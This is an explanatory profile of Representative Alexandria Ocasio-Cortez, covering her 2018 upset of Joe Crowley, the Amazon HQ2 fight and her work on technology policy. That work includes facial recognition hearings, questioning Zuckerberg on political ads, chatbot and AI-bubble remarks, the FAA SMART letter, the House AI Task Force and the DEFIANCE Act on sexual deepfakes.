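# Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez: from Bronx organizer to House member working on technology and AI

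## Education, organizing and the 2018 election

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. Since January 2019 she has represented New York's 14th congressional district, which covers the eastern Bronx and part of northern Queens, and she won a fifth term in November 2026. She belongs to the Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing membership organization. Her best-known proposals concern climate, health care and immigration. She began working on technology issues in her first weeks in office, during a fight over an Amazon office complex. She then took them up in her committees' hearings, a 2024 House task force on AI, a bill on deepfakes (images, video or recordings made or altered with software that falsely appear to show a real person), and a campaign on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and other online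 services.

### Education and early jobs

At Yorktown High School, north of New York City, Ocasio-Cortez tested how antioxidants affect the lifespan of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The project won second place in microbiology at the 2007 Intel International Science and Engineering Fair, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory named a small asteroid after her for the prize. A popular meme later claimed that she had placed second in the whole fair. Snopes' *Did U.S. Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Graduate Cum Laude from Boston University?* (2019) corrected the error. She entered Boston University as a science major and switched to economics.

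Her degree became a minor political dispute because some opponents claimed that she had studied only international relations and had no real training in economics. A Boston University spokesperson told Snopes that she graduated in 2011 with one Bachelor of Arts degree and two majors, international relations and economics. Her cum laude honors apply to the whole degree, not to either major. The university's *Two Pardee School Alumnae Win Congressional Seats in 2024* described her the same way years later.

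As a student, she interned from 2008 to 2009 in the foreign affairs and immigration office of Senator Ted Kennedy of Massachusetts. By her own account, she was the only Spanish speaker there, so she took the calls from people whose relatives had been detained by immigration agents. At the National Hispanic Institute, which runs leadership programs for young Latinos, she took part in the youth legislature in high school, interned in college and later became an educational director. After graduating, she returned to the Bronx and founded Brook Avenue Press, a small publishing venture meant to produce books that showed the borough in a good light.

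Neither of those last two roles was paying her by the time she ran for office. Ocasio-Cortez's *Financial Disclosure Report* (2018), which candidates must file with the House, lists both positions, but her only earned income for 2017 was $26,581 in wages from a Manhattan taqueria, where she waited tables and tended bar. When President Donald Trump called her a "young bartender" in 2019, he correctly named her most recent ordinary job but left out much of her background.

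"Bronx organizer" refers mainly to Ocasio-Cortez's work in the Bronx for the 2016 presidential primary campaign of Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who later became her ally on AI. The phrase can be misread as meaning a career with a union or a neighborhood association. Ballotpedia's *New York's 14th Congressional District election (June 26, 2018 Democratic primary)* describes her as a volunteer on the Sanders campaign, while other outlets call her an organizer for it. Both descriptions can be true, because campaigns commonly rely on volunteers to recruit and direct other volunteers. Newsday used the broader label "community organizer" during the 2018 race, and HeraldNet reported that she told reporters on the night she won, "I organized in this community." She listed no community-organizing employer in her disclosures.

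### How she beat Joe Crowley

After the 2016 election, Ocasio-Cortez's brother submitted her name to Brand New Congress, a group founded by former Sanders staff members to recruit new candidates without political careers. That December she traveled to the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota, where protesters were trying to stop an oil pipeline. Brand New Congress called her just after the visit, and she filed her statement of candidacy in May 2017. A second organization, Justice Democrats, also backed her. Her *Financial Disclosure Report* (2019) lists her as one of its directors from November 2017 until the end of June 2018, four days after the primary.

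Her opponent, Joe Crowley, had served in the House since 1999. As chair of the House Democratic Caucus, he was the chamber's fourth-ranking Democrat, and colleagues talked of him as a future speaker. He also ran the Democratic Party in Queens. Nobody had challenged him in a primary since 2004. New York's primaries are closed, so only voters already registered with a party can help choose its candidate for the general election. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost six to one in the 14th district, so the Democratic primary in practice decided who went to Congress.

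The two candidates were closer on policy than later accounts suggest. Both supported a $15 minimum wage and Medicare for All, the proposal for a single public health insurance program, although Ocasio-Cortez said that her campaign had pushed Crowley leftward. She said they differed most in who paid for their campaigns. She refused money from lobbyists and from corporate political action committees (PACs), which companies use to channel donations to candidates. Cassano (2018), in *Influx of Corporate Cash Unable to Save Crowley as Ocasio-Cortez Wins Primary*, put Crowley's corporate PAC money at about $1.1 million. Relying on PACs was not unusual for an incumbent. Kotch (2018) looked at four sitting House Democrats who faced challengers on the day of the primary and found that PACs had supplied nearly half of their funds.

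How badly Crowley outspent her depends on what one counts and when one stops counting. Ballotpedia gives a gap of 22 to 1, but for money *raised* through March 31, 2018. Newsday arrived at almost 15 to 1 by setting Crowley's spending from January 2017 through March 2018, which it put at $1.7 million, against the $115,000 or so that Ocasio-Cortez had raised. City Limits compared spending with spending, $3.4 million to $207,000, through June 6. The often-repeated ratio of 18 to 1 appeared in PBS coverage with no period attached. The campaigns' own reports to the Federal Election Commission, collected in ProPublica's *Crowley For Congress* and ProPublica's *Alexandria Ocasio Cortez For Congress*, add up as follows once later corrections are in:

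| Spending from the start of 2017 through | Crowley | Ocasio-Cortez | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2018 | $2.32 million | $81,000 | 28 to 1 |
| June 6, 2018 | $3.43 million | $210,000 | 16 to 1 |
| December 31, 2018 | $5.12 million | $1.78 million | 3 to 1 |

The June 6 row is the best guide to the primary, and it supports City Limits' account. Newsday's $1.7 million looks too low for its period. But the June 6 figures stop twenty days before the vote. In the next reports, for June 7 to June 30, Ocasio-Cortez spent another $417,000 and Crowley $554,000, and the totals don't show how much of either sum was spent before election day. She may have closed more of the gap with Crowley than the usual account suggests. The full-year row is no use for judging the primary because it includes the large sums she received after winning.

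The campaign had little to spend on advertising for most of the race, so it relied on social media and on volunteers who canvassed the district. Crowley missed two of three candidate debates, according to City Limits. He sent a former city councilwoman in his place to the last of them, eight days before the vote, and the New York Times editorial board criticized him for it. Missing the debates fit the complaint Ocasio-Cortez was already making at people's doors, that he was absent from the district. This helped her, though it is hard to know how many votes it changed.

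On June 26, 2018, she beat Crowley by 16,898 votes to 12,880, or 56.7% to 43.3%. The New York City Board of Elections certified counts of 12,395 to 8,808 in Queens (*Statement and Return Report for Certification*, 2018) and 4,503 to 4,072 in the Bronx. Nearly nine-tenths of her 4,018-vote lead came from Queens, where Crowley ran the party machine.

Turnout in the primary was low. The district had 235,745 registered Democrats that April, according to Gotham Gazette's *A Closer Look at Voter Turnout in 2018 New York Congressional Primaries*, and 29,983 ballots appear in the certified returns, a turnout of 12.7%. Gotham Gazette reported 11.8% based on an incomplete count, while City Limits reported about 13% of active Democrats. Ocasio-Cortez won with votes from roughly 7% of the district's registered Democrats. If 2,010 of her voters had chosen Crowley instead, he would have kept the seat.

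Low turnout made the upset possible, but it doesn't explain why Ocasio-Cortez benefited, since a small electorate would normally be expected to favor an incumbent with a party organization. Turnout was similar to the 12.4% in Crowley's last contested primary, in 2004. Steven Romalewski of the CUNY Center for Urban Research, who mapped the results, told Gotham Gazette that she drew support from almost every neighborhood and did best in areas that were not predominantly Hispanic. Her win was therefore not simply a result of the district becoming more Hispanic, an explanation that circulated at the time. The pattern fits a campaign that found and turned out its supporters across the district, though vote maps cannot be used to separate the effect of canvassing from impatience with Crowley.

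Ocasio-Cortez won the general election on November 6 with 110,318 votes, or 78%. The Republican, Anthony Pappas, an economics professor who did not actively campaign, received 19,202. Crowley, who was still on the ballot for two minor parties, received 9,348. At 29, Ocasio-Cortez became the youngest woman to serve in Congress.

### Amazon's Queens headquarters

Her first conflict with a technology company began before she took her seat. In November 2018 Amazon chose Long Island City, a Queens neighborhood near her district, for one of two large new headquarters. On February 14, 2019, six weeks into her term, the company dropped the plan after politicians and activists objected to the public subsidies, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Amazon drops New York City as HQ2 site after mounting opposition* (2019).

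Amazon had promised 25,000 jobs at an average salary of $150,000. In return, the state and city offered about $3 billion, or about $120,000 per job. The Nation's *New York Fights—and Amazon Flees* reports that most of this would have come through incentives that any qualifying employer receives automatically for creating jobs, and $500 million through grants at the state's discretion. Because most of the $3 billion depended on jobs that Amazon had yet to create, the withdrawal did not free the same amount for subways or schools, contrary to a common misunderstanding.

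Supporters weighed the subsidies against an expected $27 billion in tax revenue, a figure Fortune (2019) also used. The Nation reported that Governor Andrew Cuomo expected this revenue over ten years, while REDEF gives a period of 25 years, with $14 billion going to the state and more than $13.5 billion to the city. The longer period is much more plausible, because $27 billion over ten years would be $2.7 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the combined salaries of all 25,000 employees.

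Cuomo, a Democrat who had negotiated the deal with Mayor Bill de Blasio, was furious. In a statement that Publishers Weekly printed, he accused a small group of politicians of putting their own interests above their community. fDi Intelligence quoted his demand that opponents "be held accountable for this lost economic opportunity". Ocasio-Cortez, the project's best-known opponent, was an obvious target. Time reported that she had already questioned the jobs figure on Twitter.

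Other critics of the incentives had more detailed objections. The city council's finance committee calculated that the project could cost $987 million more than the city had claimed, according to REDEF, because officials had assumed only the minimum jobs and investment. Because the state was involved, Amazon could also bypass the city's usual seven-month review of public land. The credit-rating firm Moody's had warned in November that incentives might eventually outweigh revenue, particularly if Amazon fell short of its promises. It also said the winning places would probably have to improve their infrastructure, transport and schools, possibly by borrowing heavily. But when Amazon pulled out, a vice president at Moody's called it a setback for New York and blamed politics and "anti-business sentiment", The Bond Buyer reported.

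By the officials' estimates, the deal would have paid for itself several times over, even with the extra $987 million. The case against it therefore rests on distrust of those estimates, or on the view that one of the world's richest companies should not get public money for an expansion it could afford. Both positions are reasonable, but neither refutes the claim that the city lost jobs. The number lost is less certain than Cuomo made it sound. The 25,000 jobs were a promise, and Amazon, which already employed 5,000 people in the city, said it still planned to add more there, according to Banker & Tradesman.

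As a federal politician, Ocasio-Cortez had no vote on the project, and she did not stop it alone. Union leaders had organized protests over Amazon's treatment of organized labor. The leader of the state Senate had nominated a fierce critic of the deal to the state board that controlled the plan, a far more direct threat than anything a new House member could do. Corey Johnson, the speaker of the city council, was also a prominent opponent. In a statement quoted in WHYY's *Amazon drops plans for New York headquarters*, Amazon blamed "state and local politicians" who would not work with it and cited a poll it had commissioned in which most New Yorkers supported the project. Ocasio-Cortez celebrated the withdrawal, saying in remarks reported by Truthout that it proved "anything is possible".

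## Committee seats and questioning on surveillance, platforms and chatbots

Ocasio-Cortez's committee seats gave her a formal role in many later arguments about technology, which she had lacked in the Amazon dispute. Members of a House committee question witnesses, normally for five minutes each, and can add documents to the official record. They also debate, amend and vote on bills in meetings called markups. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which hearings to hold and which bills to mark up. Democrats controlled the House for her first four years. Republicans took control in January 2023, before AI became a major subject in Congress, so she has mostly asked questions about AI at hearings whose topics Republicans chose.

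| Committee | Her years | Her party's position | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 2019–2025 | Majority until 2023, then minority | Investigations of federal agencies and of companies |
| Financial Services | 2019–2023 | Majority | Banks, markets, housing |
| Natural Resources | 2023–2025 | Minority | Public land, mining, energy on federal land |
| Energy and Commerce | Since 2025 | Minority | Energy, health, communications, consumer protection |

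### The Oversight leadership race

In 2023 Ocasio-Cortez became vice ranking member of the House Oversight Committee, second to the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee. She ran for ranking member in December 2024 against Gerry Connolly, a 74-year-old Virginian who had served in the House since 2009. House Democrats chose Connolly by 131 votes to 84.

She then left Oversight for Energy and Commerce. Connolly, who had announced a cancer diagnosis shortly before the vote, died in May 2025. Ocasio-Cortez had already decided not to run for the vacancy, telling reporters that her colleagues' attitude to seniority had not changed enough. She may have been too pessimistic, since in June House Democrats chose Robert Garcia of California, who had entered the House four years after her, over Stephen Lynch, a member since 2001. But she might still have lost, because some colleagues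 may have objected to her for reasons other than her age.

The move was arguably a gain for her work on technology policy. Oversight can investigate almost anything but writes few major laws, while bills on privacy, online platforms and much of AI go through Energy and Commerce. She has used her seat there to press witnesses about data centers. The parties assign committee seats again in each new Congress, next in January 2027.

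### Facial recognition

Her best-known questioning on AI came early, at a May 22, 2019 Oversight hearing on facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored photographs. One witness was Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against algorithmic bias, the tendency of a system to make more or worse errors for some groups of people than others. According to the official transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Buolamwini testified that she sometimes had to wear a white mask before such software would detect her face.

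Ocasio-Cortez asked Buolamwini whether the algorithms were most effective on women, people of color, or people of different gender expressions. Buolamwini answered no each time. She said they worked best on "white men," and gave the same answer when Ocasio-Cortez asked who mostly designed them. Ocasio-Cortez concluded that companies were trying to impose on the whole country a technology that worked well for only one group. She asked whether it could worsen inequalities in criminal justice, and Buolamwini said it already was.

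The questioning was effective because in about a minute it turned a technical finding into something viewers could follow and repeat, but it also made the finding sound broader than it was. The error rates Buolamwini reported came from software that guesses whether a face is male or female, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. She told the committee that products from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon were wrong no more than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men, and in the worst case more than 30% of the time for darker-skinned women. She blamed the data that companies and government testers used. One federal test set, for example, was 75% male and 80% lighter-skinned. Having few women or Black engineers may help explain why nobody noticed, but her studies did not measure that.

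The figures were also soon out of date. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women in IBM's product and 20.8% in Microsoft's. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), IBM's rate had halved to about 17% and Microsoft's had dropped to 1.5%. Amazon, which they tested for the first time, had a rate of 31%. The companies that had received bad publicity had improved the most, which suggests that the problem was fixable and that public pressure helped.

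*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a larger study published in December 2019, tested actual face matching. Patrick Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests such software, examined 189 algorithms. In many of them, false matches between two different people were 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. A few of the most accurate algorithms showed little or no such difference when searching a database. Overall accuracy has improved greatly since then. The bias Ocasio-Cortez described was real in 2019, including in the kind of software police use, but it varied enormously between products. The 30% figure is an old result about a different task, not the error rate of facial recognition today.

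Her legal argument was weaker. She suggested that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, had established the right to privacy, and that "the same principle that keeps a legislator out of my womb" would keep Facebook and its algorithms off people's faces. The Supreme Court had already recognized a constitutional right to privacy in 1965, and it overturned *Roe* in 2022. More importantly, constitutional rights restrain governments, not private companies, so keeping Facebook away from people's faces would take a statute. She put the idea to a witness, Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union, who pointed instead to recent rulings that limit police searches of phones and location records.

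Another witness, Clare Garvie of Georgetown University, qualified the claim that companies were spying on Americans on a massive scale. Garvie said most police systems searched driver's license photographs or mug shots, which government agencies had collected. Ocasio-Cortez did have evidence of a commercial link to law enforcement. She put into the record a Washington Post article about a meeting between Amazon and immigration officials about the company's facial recognition system.

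The committee returned to facial recognition on January 15, 2020, this time looking at commercial uses. Ocasio-Cortez focused on consent. She said people who use an app to give themselves puppy ears may not realize that a company or a government could be collecting their facial data and might use it to track them for years. This was a better argument for regulating companies than the one from *Roe*, because it doesn't depend on the Constitution or on the software being inaccurate. Buolamwini had made a related point in 2019, warning that accurate systems would also invite abuse without regulation.

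Congress passed no general law on facial recognition afterward, although the first hearing had shown unusual agreement between the parties. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, called the technology's spread a "scary thought" and said the lack of regulation needed to change. Democrats introduced a bill in June 2020 to stop federal agencies from using the technology, but it never reached a vote. That month Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. The company acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and after years of work by researchers and civil liberties groups. The hearings may have added to the pressure, but it would be hard to credit any one member's questions.

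### Mark Zuckerberg and political advertising

Between those two hearings, on October 23, 2019, Facebook's chief executive appeared before the Financial Services Committee at a hearing on Libra, the company's planned digital currency. Ocasio-Cortez spent much of her time asking about political advertising. Facebook had recently confirmed that it would not send politicians' advertisements to its outside fact-checkers, and she wanted to know "how far I can push this".

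Ocasio-Cortez first asked Zuckerberg whether she could pay to show the wrong election date to people in mostly Black neighborhoods. He said no, because Facebook removed content that might suppress voting, whoever posted it. She then asked whether she could run ads in Republican primaries falsely claiming that the candidates had voted for the Green New Deal, her own climate proposal. He did not know for certain but answered, "I think probably." When she pressed him on whether he saw a problem, he said that lying was bad, but that voters should generally be able to see for themselves that a politician had lied.

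Under the policy described in the two answers, Facebook would remove a politician's lie about how to vote but would probably carry a lie about an opponent. Within days, a left-wing political action committee tested the policy with an advertisement that falsely showed Republican senator Lindsey Graham supporting the Green New Deal. Facebook took it down, saying that the exemption covered politicians, not political groups. Adriel Hampton, the activist behind the advertisement, then registered as a candidate for governor of California. Facebook refused him the exemption too, saying he had registered only to get around its rules.

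Zuckerberg's position was stronger than the exchange suggested. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor advertisements by legally qualified candidates, so television stations must also carry candidates' lies. Many people would also be uneasy about one company deciding which political claims voters may see. But her first question exposed the weakness in his position, which was that Facebook let a campaign pick a narrow audience, while a television advertisement reaches everyone watching, including opponents who can answer it.

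After the hearing, Facebook kept the exemption and Congress passed no law on false political advertising. A ban on false claims would have faced serious free-speech objections in court. In five minutes of questioning, Ocasio-Cortez got Zuckerberg to commit himself publicly on a point his company had left vague, and the exchange spread widely online.

### Chatbots and the AI bubble

Her most quoted remarks on the AI industry's finances come from an Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on the risks and benefits of chatbots, held on November 18, 2025. The first two witnesses listed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025) were psychiatrists. A clip that circulated in November 2026 appears to show the same remarks rather than a new forecast.

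Ocasio-Cortez connected mental health to the economy. Common Dreams quoted her as saying that the country was facing "a massive economic bubble" and that, depending on how exposed the economy was, "we could see 2008-style threats to economic stability." She said that if the bubble burst, the government should not bail out AI companies while it denied Americans health care and food assistance. She said those denials were helping to cause the mental crises that people then took to chatbots. Quartz reported her more direct accusation that the companies' products were partly to blame for mental health problems. These claims need different evidence because the first concerns why distressed people turn to chatbots and the second concerns how chatbots affect them.

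Quartz also called her the first prominent Democrat to publicly oppose a bailout of AI firms. If so, she preceded Senator Elizabeth Warren by only hours. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), dated the same day as the hearing, Warren demanded details of any plan to support OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with public money.

An investment bubble exists when people pay far more for assets than the eventual profits will justify, so it is hard to identify before it bursts. A year after the hearing, no AI bubble had burst. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost triple the figure a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it was spending about two dollars for every dollar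 it took in. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly.

Customers clearly want the product, but it is much less clear whether they will pay enough to cover its cost. Spending continues, and the International Energy Agency expects about $4 trillion of investment related to data centers by 2030. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. This doesn't prove that there is a bubble, but it makes the word more reasonable than the industry's growth alone would suggest.

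The comparison with 2008 is a separate claim and harder to support. The fall in technology stocks in 2000 wiped out a great deal of wealth but led to only a mild recession. The 2008 crisis was far worse because banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage investments, and the failure of one threatened the others. An AI crash would resemble 2008 only if lenders had a lot of money at risk in AI, and losses at OpenAI fall first on its shareholders. Ocasio-Cortez allowed for this by making her warning depend on "exposure". A crash would still do some wider damage, because AI investment has become important to growth. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributed part of an upward revision in third-quarter growth to the AI build-out, and a sudden stop would remove that support.

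The Trump administration had already sided with Ocasio-Cortez against a bailout, at least officially. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote in early November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout because other companies would replace any that failed. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers, although it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. Warren and Ocasio-Cortez evidently did not trust these assurances.

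A good reason to rule out a rescue in advance is that lenders who expect one will take bigger risks. But such promises are hard to keep. Governments usually rescue companies in a crisis to protect other people who would suffer from the collapse, and a future Congress would face that choice whatever anyone said in 2025. In an article that Common Dreams quoted, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that government contracts and favorable regulation were already protecting AI companies from a downturn. If they are right, opposing a bailout would leave much of that support in place. In May 2026, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which opposes concentrated corporate power, discussed a report on alternatives to bailouts in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026).

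### The air traffic control letter

In October 2026 Ocasio-Cortez and five other House Democrats led a letter asking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to pause its use of an AI system that was outside her committee's area. The FAA had begun using the tool, called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), on September 21 for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. More than two dozen lawmakers joined the request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*.

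SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, traffic and controller staffing, to predict where too many flights will converge. It does not direct planes. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* (Pope, 2026), specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's national command center in Virginia, which passes them to the relevant facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remained in charge.

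In the October 9 text released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), the lawmakers anticipated that defense, citing research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendations, particularly when overworked. Controllers were already short-staffed, and the lawmakers had heard that some safety workers learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. The lawmakers had seen no safety evaluation. They objected to the choice of test site because a midair collision near Reagan National Airport had killed 67 people in January 2025.

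Having people approve each recommendation is a real safeguard, and a bad recommendation seems more likely to cause delays or overload a stretch of airspace than to send two planes toward each other. The lawmakers did not show that SMART was dangerous, but they had a better argument about procedure. White House rules classify AI used in traffic control systems as high-impact, which requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and training for operators. The lawmakers asked whether the department had classified SMART as high-impact and, if so, requested the paperwork. An agency that had followed the rules should have been able to answer quickly.

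Some members of the group were more alarmed than others. A week before the date on the letter, Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the group's leaders, said that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

The lawmakers asked for answers by October 19. On November 10, 50 days after SMART's launch, the FAA instead extended it to airspace managed by all 22 of its regional control centers. Pope noted that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions. They had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first. If so, the FAA cut it short by 40 days. But in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez described a plan to expand nationwide within 90 days, and by that account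 the agency was on schedule. The FAA reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, a small sample for judging a national system, and time saved does not measure safety.

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure halted flights nationwide for nearly five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). The timing still drew more attention to SMART.

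Letters from members of Congress do not legally oblige an agency to stop a program, and Ocasio-Cortez does not sit on the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which oversees the FAA. In October, Democrats on that committee separately asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, for a review, Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*. On November 24 their ranking member, Rick Larsen, led 24 House Democrats in a new letter, complaining that they had still received no substantive evidence of proper testing and asking for a reply by November 30. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

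## The 2024 House AI Task Force and the deepfake bill

In her hearings and letters, Ocasio-Cortez mostly reacted to decisions that companies and agencies had already made. In 2024 she had two chances to shape policy at an earlier stage, through a seat on the House AI task force and her own bill on sexual deepfakes.

On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed twelve members to a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Two Californians led it, Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. According to Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024), the group's job was to write a report with principles, recommendations and policy proposals from both parties. It could not pass laws or send bills to the House floor, which remained the regular committees' job.

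### What the Task Force recommended

The Task Force delivered its report on December 17, 2024. The report is 253 pages long and has 15 chapters, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). Four of the chapters relate to subjects that Ocasio-Cortez has worked on.

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (2024) found that no single technical method reliably separates real content from fake. It advised Congress to address demonstrable harms from synthetic content before speculative ones and to make sure victims have the tools they need. It warned that improper use of AI can break existing laws and deprive people of their rights, and it wanted humans involved when AI informs highly consequential decisions. The chapter on education and work is mostly about training people in AI skills, but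 the task force also recommended monitoring how AI affects worker protections. It called for better tracking of data centers' electricity use and said the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure should bear most of its cost.

These recommendations are cautious, and many of the 89 are for Congress to study, support or monitor something. This is probably because 24 people, ranging from Ocasio-Cortez to conservative Republicans, had to agree on them. In a statement published by Rep. Hakeem Jeffries's office in *HOUSE BIPARTISAN TASK FORCE ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE DELIVERS REPORT*, Lieu called the report "only the first step." In May 2026 Lieu sponsored a bill on deepfakes and whistleblowers that drew on the recommendations, according to his office in *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

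Little is recorded about Ocasio-Cortez's own part in the Task Force. She was one of its 24 members, but the announcements of its launch and its report quote only the party leaders and the two chairs. The recommendations belong to the whole group, so none can be credited to her individually, and she may not have agreed with all of them. Her deepfake bill did not come out of the Task Force. She introduced it two weeks after the group began and nine months before it reported.

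### What the deepfake bill would do

The Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act, or DEFIANCE Act, would give victims of sexual deepfakes a civil right of action, a legal right to sue the person who caused a harm, separate from any criminal prosecution. Since 2022 federal law has let people sue over the sharing of real intimate images. The text that the Senate passed in January 2026, U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, would extend that law to fakes. An image or video would count as an "intimate digital forgery" if it met four conditions:

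- It shows nudity or explicit sexual conduct.
- Viewers can identify a real person in it, whether from the face, a feature such as a birthmark, or information displayed with it.
- Someone used AI or other technology to falsify the person or the sexual content, which includes altering a real photograph.
- A reasonable person looking at the whole image could not tell it from an authentic one.

A label marking the image as fake would make no difference because, according to the bill's findings, labels do not reduce the harm. Ocasio-Cortez made a related argument for the bill from her own experience. In remarks printed in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), she said that people had targeted her and other women in public life with such images, and that the purpose was "power, domination, and humiliation." An image can humiliate someone even if everyone who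 sees it knows that it is fake. By that logic, the fourth condition is hard to justify because it excludes crude fakes, which can also humiliate, though it does keep cartoons and obvious parody out of court.

The person shown could sue anyone who knowingly shared the forgery, made or kept it intending to share it, or asked for it and received it. The plaintiff would have to prove that she had not consented and that the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it (roughly, ignored an obvious risk). Someone who made a forgery and never meant to share it could also be liable, but only if they knew or recklessly disregarded that making it was likely to harm the person shown. Someone who came across the image and looked at it would not be liable. A legal guardian could sue on behalf of a child.

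A plaintiff who won could claim a fixed $150,000 without proving any financial loss, or $250,000 if the case was tied to actual or attempted stalking, harassment or sexual assault. She could instead claim her actual losses, including any profits the defendant had made. The defendant would also owe her reasonable legal fees, and the court could add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the image.

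A victim would have ten years to sue from the day she discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later. Judges could let her sue under a pseudonym, seal or redact documents that identify her, and keep the images in the court's custody. Without these protections, she would normally have to give her name in federal court, and the lawsuit could make things worse by drawing more attention to the image. But the bill leaves them to the judge's discretion, so she would have to file without knowing whether she would get them.

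### How it compares with the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has already passed one law on the subject, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which was signed in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

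Suppose a 19-year-old student finds a realistic fake nude of herself on a social media site. A classmate made it from one of her vacation photos and posted it. He also sent a copy to a friend who had asked for one.

| Who | Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Under the DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The classmate who made and posted it | Up to two years in prison if he meant to harm her or did harm her | She can sue him for at least $150,000 |
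| The same classmate, if he had kept it to himself | No crime | She can sue if he knew or recklessly disregarded that making it was likely to harm her |
| The friend who asked for a copy | No crime unless he publishes it | She can sue him too |
| The site | Must remove it within 48 hours of her request | No new duty to remove it |
| A stranger who saw it | No crime | No lawsuit |

The student can demand removal herself, but only federal prosecutors can bring the criminal case, and they may have little time for a dispute between two students. The DEFIANCE Act would let her sue without them, and she would only have to show that her account is more likely true than not. Because she found the image at 19, she could sue until she was 29, or until 28 if she had found it at 15.

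In her 2026 remarks, Ocasio-Cortez said that the earlier law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, "gave us removal" and that her bill would add "recourse and restitution." The Act already requires convicted offenders to pay victims restitution, but a victim gets nothing from the offender unless prosecutors take the case and win.

### Two passages through the Senate

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the first House version on March 6, 2024, with four Democratic and four Republican cosponsors, according to ProPublica's *H.R.7569* (2024). It was the companion to a matching Senate bill led by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican.

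Some of the statistics Ocasio-Cortez has used to promote the DEFIANCE Act are weak. She said in her office's *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024) that 96% of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography. That figure comes from a 2019 study, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act* acknowledges, so it predates the AI image generators now in wide use. By January 2026 she was saying that over 90% of all the deepfake images AI had ever generated were nonconsensual pornography, which a 2019 count of videos cannot establish. She also said that one in eight teenagers knows a friend who has been a target, and then that a student "most likely" knows a victim. The one-in-eight figure is alarming, but it means that most teenagers do not know a friend who has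 been targeted.

Durbin tried to pass the Senate bill in June 2024 by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the recorded vote and fails if a single senator objects. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. No one objected in July, and the Senate passed the bill. The House version never left the Judiciary Committee, and both versions lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

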